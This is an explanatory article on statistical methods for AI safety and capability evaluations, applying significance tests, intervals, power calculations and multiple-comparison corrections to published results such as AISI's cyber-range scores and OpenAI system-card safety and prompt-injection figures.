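The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to measure how far a model can carry a cyberattack without help. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Completing it shows a dangerous capability, so a higher score is worse for safety. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for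 a newer checkpoint of the same model.

The success rate doubled in a month, but AISI would see a gap at least this large more than a third of the time even if the two checkpoints were equally capable. In that case, the nine successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine attempts from 20, and in 31,060 of them (18.5%) the first checkpoint gets three successes or fewer. The opposite result, in which it gets six or more, is equally likely, so the p-value is 0.37.

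The unpaired z-score here is 1.41, which gives a p-value of 0.16, less than half of Fisher's. The normal approximation behind it is unreliable with only ten attempts per model, while Fisher's test tends to err the other way, by being too cautious. The difference is not significant by either test. To get a Fisher p-value below 0.05 against 3 of 10, the later checkpoint would have needed 9 of 10, since 8 of 10 gives 0.07.

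The comparison also requires the same setup in both months. Both posts describe the same 32-step range, ten attempts and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, describes the original agent as a standard one that alternates between reasoning and using tools, with access to the hacking software in Kali Linux. AISI does not state in either post whether it kept the agent software and the version of the range unchanged between April and May. The setups are similar enough to make the comparison worthwhile, but a change in the agent could also produce a difference in scores.

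AISI also bases its claim that the newer checkpoint is stronger on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the first checkpoint could not finish and the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI doesn't say how many attempts the first checkpoint made there. If it also made ten, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21 for Cooling Tower alone, and an exact test that combines the two ranges gives about 0.07. The combined evidence for an improvement would then be considerably stronger than the evidence from the 3 and the 6 alone, but it would still miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

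Whether an attempt finishes is also a crude measure of a 32-step attack. AISI reports that the first checkpoint completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April. Comparing the ten step counts from each checkpoint would use much more of the information in the runs, and an outsider could do this if AISI published the count for every attempt.

### When the usual interval fails

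The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. The curve can fit poorly when there are few results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measures how much this matters.

They ran a simulation so that they would know the true success rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. For each dataset they computed intervals by several methods, then measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate.

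The normal-theory intervals fell well short of their stated coverage on small tests. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which testers compute by resampling their own results thousands of times, also fell short. Two methods did well at every size:

- The Wilson interval is a formula for yes-or-no results that remains sensible near 0% and 100%. With observed rate p, n items and z = 1.96, it is (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).
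- The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every true rate is equally plausible. After k violations in n items, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n - k, and the interval is its middle 95%.

A third method, the Clopper–Pearson (or "exact") interval, guarantees at least the stated coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues find it wider than necessary. The next table gives 95% intervals, in percent, for four results.

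| Result | Normal theory | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.6 |
| 1 of 100 | -1.0 to 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.4 | 0.0 to 5.4 |
| 3 of 10 | 1.6 to 58.4 | 10.8 to 60.3 | 6.7 to 65.2 |
| 42 of 1,000 | 3.0 to 5.4 | 3.1 to 5.6 | 3.0 to 5.6 |

The worst failures are in the first two rows. A model with no violations gets an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that 100 prompts proved it perfectly safe, and a model with one violation gets an interval that includes impossible negative rates. The methods nearly agree by the last row.

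Coverage of 92.5% is acceptable for a capability test with a score near 50%. But the simulated rates covered the whole range evenly, and violation rates on safety tests are often close to zero, where coverage can be much worse. If the true violation rate is 1%, the normal-theory interval from a test of 100 prompts contains it only about 63% of the time, mainly because more than a third of runs have no violations. With 300 prompts, coverage is still only about 80%. The paper's full title advises against the CLT for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but for rare violations a few hundred prompts are not enough either. The number of violations is a better guide than the number of prompts. With fewer than about ten violations, a Wilson or exact interval is the wiser choice whatever the size of the test.

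Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests whose items came in families. Miller's clustered standard errors gave poor coverage when these tests were small, and only a Bayesian model of the families had the right coverage at every size. In simulations where two models answered the same items, the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference did badly on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian method in that case, or an unpaired one as an easier substitute.

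Miller recommends computing standard errors from the CLT and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most tests. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the CLT for tests with thousands of items, but they argue that the alternatives are about as easy to apply and no worse on large tests, so nobody needs to decide whether a test is large enough. Their argument is convincing for a single violation rate, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code. It is less convincing for paired results, where their method requires a statistical model of how the two sets of answers are related. For deciding only whether a rate has changed, the exact McNemar test is easier than their method and doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

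The Bayesian method has another advantage for very small tests, because it gives the probability that one model is better than the other. If we assume beforehand that all success rates are equally plausible, the data from The Last Ones give a probability of about 90% that the later Mythos checkpoint has the higher success rate. Fisher's 0.37 is instead the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the checkpoints were equal. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with very pessimistic starting assumptions, which partly explains why the two results differ. A policymaker who has to prepare for stronger attacks would be right to care about the 90%, even though the difference between the checkpoints isn't statistically significant.

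### Rates near zero

If a test of n independent prompts produces no violations, the 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 - p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to -3.

A clean run of 1,000 prompts therefore rules out only rates above roughly 0.3%. If users sent a million prompts like those on the test, up to about 3,000 violations would be consistent with the clean run. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit, while an ordinary two-sided exact interval puts half of it there, so the interval's upper limit for 0 violations in 100 prompts is 3.6% rather than 3%.

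If the old model had no violations, a new model tested on the same items needs at least six before the decline is significant at the 0.05 level, whether the test has 50 prompts or 5,000. The two models cannot share any violations, so every violation by the new model is a disagreement. In McNemar's test, k disagreements that all go the same way have a p-value of 2/2ᵏ, which is 0.06 for five disagreements and 0.03 for six.

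In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of safe responses in a set of difficult conversations about extremism fell from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.925 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI writes that the declines in most categories are not statistically significant, but it does not name the exceptions or give the number of conversations. If there were 40 conversations, GPT-5.5 failed on three and the p-value is 0.25, while if there were 80, it failed on six and the p-value is 0.03. Both fit the reported scores, so a reader can't tell whether this decline is statistically significant.

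The same card shows a more striking change on a test of prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page or a message. The score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI tests attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. In its GPT-5.2 card, it described the test as attacks placed in simulated email connectors.

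The score fell by 3.5 points and both values look excellent, but the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about 18-fold. Rounding alone means the increase could be anywhere from 15-fold to 25-fold. The failure rate is more useful to a reader who wants to know how many attacks get through. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* used it when covering OpenAI's later tests, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Those figures come from different tests, so they do not continue the series.

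OpenAI gives neither an item count nor an interval for the connector test, but the minimum number of results can be estimated from GPT-5.4's rounded score of 0.998. At least one attack succeeded, and a single success gives 0.998 only if there were about 400 results or more. On a test of that size, GPT-5.5's 3.7% failure rate is about 15 failures. Even if GPT-5.4's one failure was on an attack that GPT-5.5 resisted, a split of 15 to 1 has an exact McNemar p-value of about 0.0005. The rise in failures is very unlikely to be chance, unless OpenAI got its results from many attempts at a much smaller set of attacks.

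The size of the rise is much less certain than its direction. With 15 failures against one, the 95% exact interval for the ratio runs from about 2-fold to more than 600-fold, because one failure is too few to estimate a rate precisely. A larger test would narrow the interval. When failures are rare, a report should give the counts next to any ratio, since an "18-fold" rise could come from 15 failures or 1,500.

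The significance test also cannot establish that the model is responsible for a difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published seven weeks earlier, reports the same 0.998 on a test with the same name. But it gives GPT-5.1 a score of 0.781, against 0.649 in the later card, and GPT-5.2 a score of 0.979, against 0.971. If the test has at least 400 items, GPT-5.1's drop of 13 points is also far too large to be due to chance. As in the GPT-5 card, the comparison values come from the latest versions of the older models, so the models may have changed between the two cards. The test may also have changed.

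By contrast, GPT-5.4's scores on this test and in all nine categories of difficult conversations are identical to three decimals in the two cards, so OpenAI probably reused its March results for that model. If OpenAI changed the connector test after March, some of the rise from 0.2% to 3.7% could come from that change.

According to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card, the attacks in the test also come from the same data it used for training, so the score does not show how a model would handle new ones. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, argued that 99.8% is far too high for a realistic test, and he took the fall as a sign that GPT-5.5 is about as robust as GPT-5.4 or modestly worse. That reading is reasonable, because the 0.2% was probably never a good estimate of how often real attacks succeed. A ratio calculated from it is a poor measure of how much riskier the new model is for someone who connects it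 to their email.

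## Sample size, "no significant change" and many comparisons

A significance test on a small benchmark will usually miss a small change. Testers can calculate beforehand how large a change their benchmark is likely to detect, and how many items they would need to detect a smaller one.

### What a benchmark of a given size can detect

Suppose the true change in the violation rate is δ and the standard error of the measured change is SE. At the 5% level, a tester calls the measured change significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured value scatters around δ, so if δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured value would fall short half the time and the power would be only 50%. The usual target is 80%. To reach it, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre.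 The minimum detectable change is therefore

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

If two models with a violation rate of p each answer n different prompts, the SE is √(2p(1 − p)/n). If they answer the same prompts and disagree on a fraction q of them, it is about √(q/n). Solving for n gives the number of items:

- Unpaired: n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/δ² for each model
- Paired: n = 7.85 × q/δ², shared by both models

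The next table applies these formulas to a violation rate of 3%, and assumes that the models disagree on 2% of shared prompts.

| True change (points) | Unpaired items per model | Shared items, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 457,000 | 157,000 |
| 0.25 | 73,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.50 | 18,300 | 6,300 |
| 1.00 | 4,600 | 1,600 |

The change in the top row is the same size as the text safety change in the Gemini 3.1 Pro table. Few safety benchmarks have close to 157,000 independent prompts, so a published change of a tenth of a point at this violation rate is almost certainly noise. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many.

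The figures in the paired column depend heavily on the assumed 2% disagreement rate. In the earlier 1,000-prompt example the models disagreed on 4.8% of prompts, which would raise the top figure from 157,000 to 377,000. Nobody can say how many items are needed to detect a given drop without knowing how often the two models disagree, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a study of how to detect damage from making a model cheaper to run. A developer can estimate the disagreement rate from earlier pairs of models.

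Miller gives a more general formula that allows for repeated answers. In one of his examples, a test with 198 questions has a minimum detectable change of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. He calculates that, under conditions he considers reasonable, a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. That is sensible advice for a capability test, but a safety test with a violation rate of 3% needs to detect much smaller changes, because a 3-point rise would mean that violations had doubled.

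Basedash, which sells data-analysis software, calculated the minimum detectable change for its test of an agent that answers questions about databases. It wanted to know whether it could switch to a model that cost 70% less. The cheaper model scored 55.9% and the current one 63.1%, a gap smaller than the minimum detectable change of about 10 points. Most of the updates the company ships are worth 1 to 3 points. When Basedash later compared the models question by question, it found a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 14.6) and kept the more expensive model.

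An interval that wide implies a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the minimum detectable change was still about 10 points. The test would detect a true drop of 7.3 points only about half the time. Basedash was somewhat lucky to get a significant result, and a developer in the same position could easily have seen "no significant change" and switched.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "unchanged"

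AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated network attack. They completed 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts, and the difference was not significant. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's exact test with ten attempts per checkpoint would give a significant result only about one time in eight. So AISI was likely to get a non-significant result even if the newer checkpoint was much better.

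AISI would need about 42 runs per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% rate from a 60% rate with an ordinary test of two proportions, and nearly 50 with the more conservative Fisher's exact test. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that would be expensive, which is a good reason to run fewer attempts but not to treat the two checkpoints as equal.

A confidence interval shows the difference between "unchanged" and "unknown". In the 1,000-prompt example, a developer could truthfully report no significant change even though the interval reached +2.6 points. An interval from -0.1 to +0.1 would support the same statement, but it would be much stronger evidence that any change was small.

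Two models can get identical scores and still behave differently. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals, mostly on capability tests. The two scores were equal in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different items right. Similarly, a new model could stop helping with fraud and start helping with weapons while its overall violation rate on a safety test stayed the same. To notice this, a reader would need to know how many items changed in each direction.

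### Showing that a model is no worse

A developer who wants to claim that a new model is no worse has to reverse the burden of proof. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the usual method, called a non-inferiority test. The tester starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the data have to rule this out. For a violation rate, the procedure is:

1. Before running the benchmark, choose a margin m, the largest rise in violations that would be tolerable.
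2. Run both models on the same items and compute the confidence interval for the change.
3. Claim that the new model is no worse only if the upper end of the interval is below m.

An equivalence test is stricter because the whole interval must lie between -m and +m. Testers usually run it as two one-sided tests (TOST) at the 5% level, which is equivalent to checking a 90% interval. EMEA's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2006), guidance from the European drug regulator, gives 2.5% as the preferred level for one-sided tests, which corresponds to a 95% interval.

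A change can be both significant and tolerable, or neither, so readers need the results of both tests. The next table uses a margin of 1 point.

| 95% interval for the rise (points) | Significant change? | Rise of 1 point ruled out? | What a developer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 to +2.6 | No | No | The test was inconclusive |
| -0.4 to +0.5 | No | Yes | No worse, within the margin |
| +0.1 to +0.7 | Yes | Yes | Slightly worse, within the margin |
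| +0.3 to +2.1 | Yes | No | Worse, possibly by more than the margin |

The third row describes a real result from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured how safety scores change when testers put a model inside different agent software. One setup, ReAct, had a statistically significant effect overall (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple tests), but the effect was also equivalent to zero within 2 points. On individual benchmarks, only 4 of 12 comparisons passed the equivalence test. On the bias test BBQ, ReAct passed, lowering the score by 0.21 points, while a multi-agent setup lowered it by 7.55 points.

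The team chose 2 points as the smallest difference that it thought could affect a deployment decision. This is the right way to choose a margin, but the right size depends on the starting rate, as the team acknowledges. Two more points may be tolerable for a model that breaks the policy on 30% of prompts, but for one that breaks it on 0.2%, a 2-point margin would allow an 11-fold increase. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) used a 3-point margin to check whether a technique for speeding up models makes them less safe, and 25 of its 27 comparisons passed. That is good evidence against a large effect, but it would not reassure a developer whose violation rate is below 1%.

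A non-inferiority test with a 95% interval needs about as many items as a test for detecting a change of the same size. Under the assumptions of the first table, if the new model is truly no different, a developer needs about 6,300 shared prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out a half-point rise. An equivalence test needs more. Singh's formula gives 2,164 items to show that two models are within 2 points of each other on the knowledge test MMLU. With his 5% one-sided tests, 2,164 items give an 80% chance of passing each test separately but only a 60% chance of passing both. An 80% chance of passing both would take about 3,000 items.

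The margin loses most of its value if the tester picks it after seeing the data, because almost any result counts as "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, used a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, and *PRISM* properly labelled the analysis exploratory.

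If nobody fixed a margin in advance, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) offers a good alternative, which is to report the tightest margin the data support. In the 1,000-prompt example, a developer using a 95% interval would write that the test rules out a rise of more than 2.6 points. Readers can then decide whether that is reassuring.

Few developers state an equivalence margin in advance or publish item-by-item results for the tasks they compare. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with either.

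### "On par" in the GPT-5.4 card

OpenAI writes in its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that the model "generally performs on par" with GPT-5.2 Thinking on difficult conversations, with "statistically significant improvements" for non-violent illicit activity and self-harm. The next table shows that card's scores as violation rates, along with the GPT-5.2 rates from OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5.

| Category | GPT-5.2, March card | GPT-5.2, April card | GPT-5.4, both cards |
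|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Non-violent illicit behavior | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Harassment | 19.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hate | 2.1% | 7.3% | 5.7% |
| Self-harm | 4.7% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Violence | 9.1% | 12.3% | 16.9% |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Sexual content, minors | 0.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% |

In the March figures, violations rose in six categories and fell in two. The violation rate for violence rose by 7.8 points, more than twice the size of the self-harm improvement that OpenAI calls significant. If both categories had the same number of conversations, the violence regression would also be significant under any unpaired test where the self-harm improvement was significant. OpenAI may have had fewer conversations about violence, or it may have used a paired test, which could give different results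 for the two categories. The card doesn't give the test or the counts, and its text doesn't mention the regression.

"On par" would be a claim of equivalence, but OpenAI does not state how large a difference would still count as equivalent. For violence, that margin would have to exceed 7.8 points even before allowing for chance. The phrase fits the average better, because the mean violation rate over the nine categories rose by only 0.9 points. But the average can change little even when one category gets much worse, and readers of a safety card are likely to care about individual categories.

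Measured against the April figures, GPT-5.4 is worse in four categories and better in four, so "on par" looks more reasonable. But the significant improvement on non-violent illicit activity shrinks from 7.7 points to 0.7. The baseline changed between the two cards, as it did on the connector test, and a significance test cannot correct for that.

OpenAI also reports that minor regressions on erotic image inputs "had low statistical significance", which could mean a p-value of 0.06 or 0.6. Reporting the exact p-value, as EMEA recommends for drug trials, would remove the ambiguity, and reporting a confidence interval would be better still.

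The same wording appears in other cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* card describes the models as generally on par with their predecessors on image inputs, then reports that one of them got worse on self-harm. The disclosure is welcome, but it shows that OpenAI uses "on par" for a general impression rather than a test result.

Elsewhere in the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI's reasoning is closer to a non-inferiority test. It estimated how often the model would produce violations in conversations resembling ordinary traffic, and concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in bad behavior. Ruling out a large increase is the right goal for a safety check, but OpenAI does not report how large an increase it had in mind or the upper end of the interval.

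### Missed regressions and false alarms

The usual 5% threshold limits false alarms, while the usual 80% power target allows a test to miss one real change in five. This balance protects patients from useless drugs when a company is trying to prove that a medicine works. But a developer who uses it to check whether a new model has become more dangerous is presuming that the model has not, unless there is strong evidence that it has.

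Drug regulators treat the two situations differently. On side effects, EMEA accepts corrections for multiple tests but adds that missing a real effect "is usually of more concern". It prefers confidence intervals to significance tests, and suggests using p-values to flag differences that deserve another look.

Kübler and colleagues also make regressions easier to detect by testing only for declines. This one-sided test halves the p-value when the new model is worse, so more regressions reach significance at the same nominal threshold. Suppose the violation rate rises from 3% with the old model to 4% with the new one on the same 1,000 prompts, and the two models disagree on 2% of them. The next table shows the effect of different thresholds in this case.

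| Test | Real rise missed | False alarm about a rise, if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, 5% | 39% | 2.5% |
| One-sided, 5% | 28% | 5% |
| One-sided, 20% | 8% | 20% |

The objection to the last row is that false alarms delay releases and use up reviewers' time, and a team that sees an alarm in every fifth unchanged category may stop taking alarms seriously. Whether the lenient threshold is reasonable depends on what follows an alarm. A false alarm takes perhaps a few days to resolve if the response is a second run with fresh prompts and a hand review, but 20% is far too lenient if an alarm automatically blocks a release.

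It makes sense to use a lenient threshold for deciding what to investigate and a strict one for announcing improvements. A false claim of progress may lead users to trust a model too much, while investigating a false alarm does little harm. The developer should choose both thresholds before the results arrive and publish them.

Saving computing time raises a similar conflict. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to change between models, because they cost money and add nothing to a comparison. Basedash keeps the questions that every model always answers correctly and treats any failure on one as an alarm. Basedash's approach is better for safety tests. A prompt that every earlier model refused adds no statistical power to a comparison of averages, but testers need to know if a new model fails on it.

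### Many categories at once

Safety reports usually contain more than one comparison. If a developer tests 12 independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With the nine categories in the GPT-5.4 table, it is 37%. Tests on categories that share prompts or a judge are not independent, so the exact figure will differ, but it will usually still be far above 5%.

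The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, a category needs a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Holm's method misses fewer real changes. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Both methods keep the chance of one or more false alarms at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

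The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories, so a report with 20 flags might contain one false alarm. The tester again sorts the p-values, finds the largest position k at which the p-value is at most k × 0.05/12, and flags every category up to that position. The limit holds for independent tests and for some common kinds of dependence.

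The table below shows the six smallest of 12 invented p-values. The other six are all above 0.10.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | Flag | 0.0042 | Flag |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | Flag | 0.0083 | Flag |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0050 | – | 0.0125 | Flag |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0056 | – | 0.0167 | Flag |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | – | 0.0208 | – |
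| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0071 | – | 0.0250 | – |

Without a correction, all six categories would get a flag. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four and Holm keeps two.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real regressions easier to miss. If a test has 80% power to detect a real change at the 5% level, its power falls to about 47% at the Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests, and restoring 80% power takes 75% more items. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched for biases that language models fail to mention, faced this trade-off. Its smallest detected effects, of 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points, came from experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections.

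A developer can lose less statistical power to corrections for multiple comparisons by naming the most important categories in advance. According to *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), guidance for drug trials, multiplicity need not be a concern if researchers choose the primary measures beforehand and treat the others as supporting evidence. A safety team could designate child safety and weapons as primary, correct for two tests, report the remaining categories with intervals, and state how many there were.

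Another option is to ask first whether anything at all got worse. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests for this:

- The pooled test adds up the disagreements from all benchmarks and runs a single McNemar test, which works best when every benchmark declines a little.
- The max drop test takes the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its noise and simulates how often chance would produce one as large, which works best when only one benchmark declines.
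- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and is a compromise between the other two.

They applied all three to compressed versions of openly available models on six capability benchmarks. One version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 points lower over about 25,000 items. Some benchmarks showed no decline and one improved slightly, but the pooled p-value was 0.00002, so the overall decline was almost certainly real.

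Kübler and colleagues also write that their tests can confidently detect a drop of 0.3%, but the evidence for this is weaker. The three p-values for the model with that drop were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and the team counts a result as significant if any of the three is below 0.05. As they acknowledge, this rule guarantees only a false alarm rate of at most 15%. Multiplying the smallest p-value by three to correct for picking the best of three tests gives 0.075, before any correction for the number of models they tested.

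In a safety report, the pooled test can also hide a regression in one category, because an improvement in another can cancel it. In the March figures, a pooled test of GPT-5.4 would have offset its losses on violence with its gains on illicit activity.

### Partial pooling

Corrections only make the significance threshold stricter, whereas partial pooling changes the estimates themselves. It treats the categories as related and pulls each noisy result towards their overall average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this with hierarchical Bayesian models, which have separate levels for items, categories and whole benchmarks.

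In the simplest version, the true changes in the different categories scatter around an average change μ with a standard deviation of τ. If category j has a measured change dⱼ with standard error SEⱼ, the pooled estimate is

estimate = w × dⱼ + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + SEⱼ²)

Suppose the average rise in violations, μ, is 0.2 points and τ is 0.5. A category with a measured rise of 2.0 points and a standard error of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.2 and an estimate of 0.56 points. If the standard error were 0.25, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 1.64 points, because more precise results get more weight. In practice, the software estimates μ and τ from the same data and includes the uncertainty about them in the final intervals.

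Luettgau and colleagues designed the software for tests with very little data, such as fewer than 20 results per evaluation, when separate estimates are least reliable. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up that uses the same package, found that ignoring how results are grouped can produce spurious differences between models. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of how reasoning effort affects scores were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups.

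UK AISI's *HiBayES* announcement goes further and claims that the method can compare many models or benchmarks without statistical adjustments. This is partly right, because the method pulls extreme noisy results towards the average, so far fewer of them look like large changes. But it does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms, and its results depend on the assumption that the categories are alike.

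That assumption is risky for safety. If a training error damages only the model's refusals about weapons, the full 2.0-point rise in the example may be real, and the pooled estimate of 0.56 would make it look minor. A developer should therefore publish the separate result next to the pooled one, and should not pool a category it has a specific reason to worry about.

Researchers can also use partial pooling to answer the question behind a non-inferiority test directly. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that analyzes two classifiers' results on many data sets together and gives the probability that the classifiers are practically equivalent. A safety team could use the same approach to report, for instance, a 93% probability that violations have risen by less than half a point.

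### Size and severity

Statistical significance depends on the number of items as much as on the size of the change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* has more than 11,000 paired trials, so even an effect far too small to matter would be statistically significant. Neither the p-value nor the size of the change measures how much harm the violations could do.

Suppose a new model gives slightly too much detail about fictional fights in 60 more responses out of 10,000 than the old model did, and the rise is statistically significant. On 1,000 prompts about weapons, the new model gives usable instructions three times, while the old model never did. This second change is not significant (exact McNemar p = 0.25). A report that listed only significant regressions would include the first change and omit the second, which is much more alarming.

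Under EMEA's guidance, drug researchers should record how severe each side effect is as well as how often it occurs. A safety report could do the same by giving the counts at each severity level for both models, next to the change in the total rate and its interval. A person should review any response at the highest level, whatever the p-value. A single weighted score would be shorter, but it could hide a rise in serious violations if minor ones fell.

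EMEA also allows researchers to leave mild events out of a count to reduce background noise, provided they explain and justify the rule. The same condition should apply when a developer dismisses a regression as "non-egregious", as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If reviewers decide what counts as egregious after they know which model got worse, they may judge its failures too kindly. They can avoid this by writing the severity scale beforehand and grading both models' responses without knowing which model produced each.

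## Rolling averages and repeated checks of a deployed model

A tester who checks a deployed model every day soon has a long series of noisy scores. The usual way to make the series readable is to plot a rolling average, which is the mean of the latest k results, recomputed each time a new one arrives:

Rₜ = (xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋ₖ₊₁)/k

Here xₜ is the score on day t. If the daily scores are independent and each has a standard error of σ, the k-day rolling average has a standard error of σ/√k. Averaging over 7 days therefore divides the standard error by about 2.6, and averaging over 30 days divides it by about 5.5. But averaging also changes the timing and shape of any real change in the model as it appears in the scores.

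### What averaging does to a dip

Suppose a deployed model responds safely to 90% of a fixed set of prompts every day, with no noise. On day 8 the score falls by 14 points, to 76%. The next table shows the 7-day average if the score recovers on day 9 and if it doesn't.

| Day | One-day dip: score | 7-day average | Lasting fall: score | 7-day average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
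| 8 | 76 | 88 | 76 | 88 |
| 9 | 90 | 88 | 76 | 86 |
| 11 | 90 | 88 | 76 | 82 |
| 14 | 90 | 88 | 76 | 76 |
| 15 | 90 | 90 | 76 | 76 |

The lasting fall happens overnight, but the rolling average declines gradually over a week. The results in a window of k days are on average (k − 1)/2 days old, or 3 days here, so the rolling average lags the real change by that much.

The one-day dip turns into a week-long slump of 2 points. The average then recovers on day 15, although the model did nothing different that day. Subtracting one average from the next explains this:

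Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − xₜ₋ₖ)/k

Each change in a rolling average depends as much on the result that just left the window as on the newest one. If the model's score had dropped to 83% on day 15, the average would still have risen from 88% to 89%, because the 83% would have replaced a 76%. A developer could then truthfully report an improving average on a day when the model's score fell.

Real faults can be shorter than the averaging window. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's notice of a fault that lowered the quality of some of Claude Opus 4.1's responses for 56.5 hours in August 2025, after a botched upgrade of the software that serves the model. A daily test would have run only two or three times during the fault, so a 7-day average would have shown less than half of the true drop.

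A rolling median, the middle value of the latest seven scores, is unaffected by a one-day dip and moves only after four bad days. This is useful if most bad days come from crashed test runs, but it makes the median a poor choice for a safety team that wants to detect bad days. The median is also about a fifth noisier than the mean when the scores follow a bell curve.

### Waves from random numbers

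Two 7-day averages taken one day apart share six of their seven daily scores, so their correlation is 6/7, or 0.86, even if the daily scores are independent. The correlation falls by 1/7 for each additional day between the averages and reaches zero once the windows no longer overlap. TU Delft's *Appendix on Moving Average (optional)* shows the same pattern in simulated data, with the correlation fading more slowly for a longer window.

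As a result, a rolling average of pure noise drifts up and down in what looks like a meaningful pattern. In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937) applied a moving average to random numbers from a public lottery, and the result had the characteristics of a business cycle (Pollock, *Spurious Cycles in Macroeconomic Data*). The Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky* calls the patterns indistinguishable from real cycles. Statisticians now call this the Slutzky-Yule effect, an irregular oscillation that a moving average may generate when the original data have none (Weisstein, *Slutzky-Yule Effect*).

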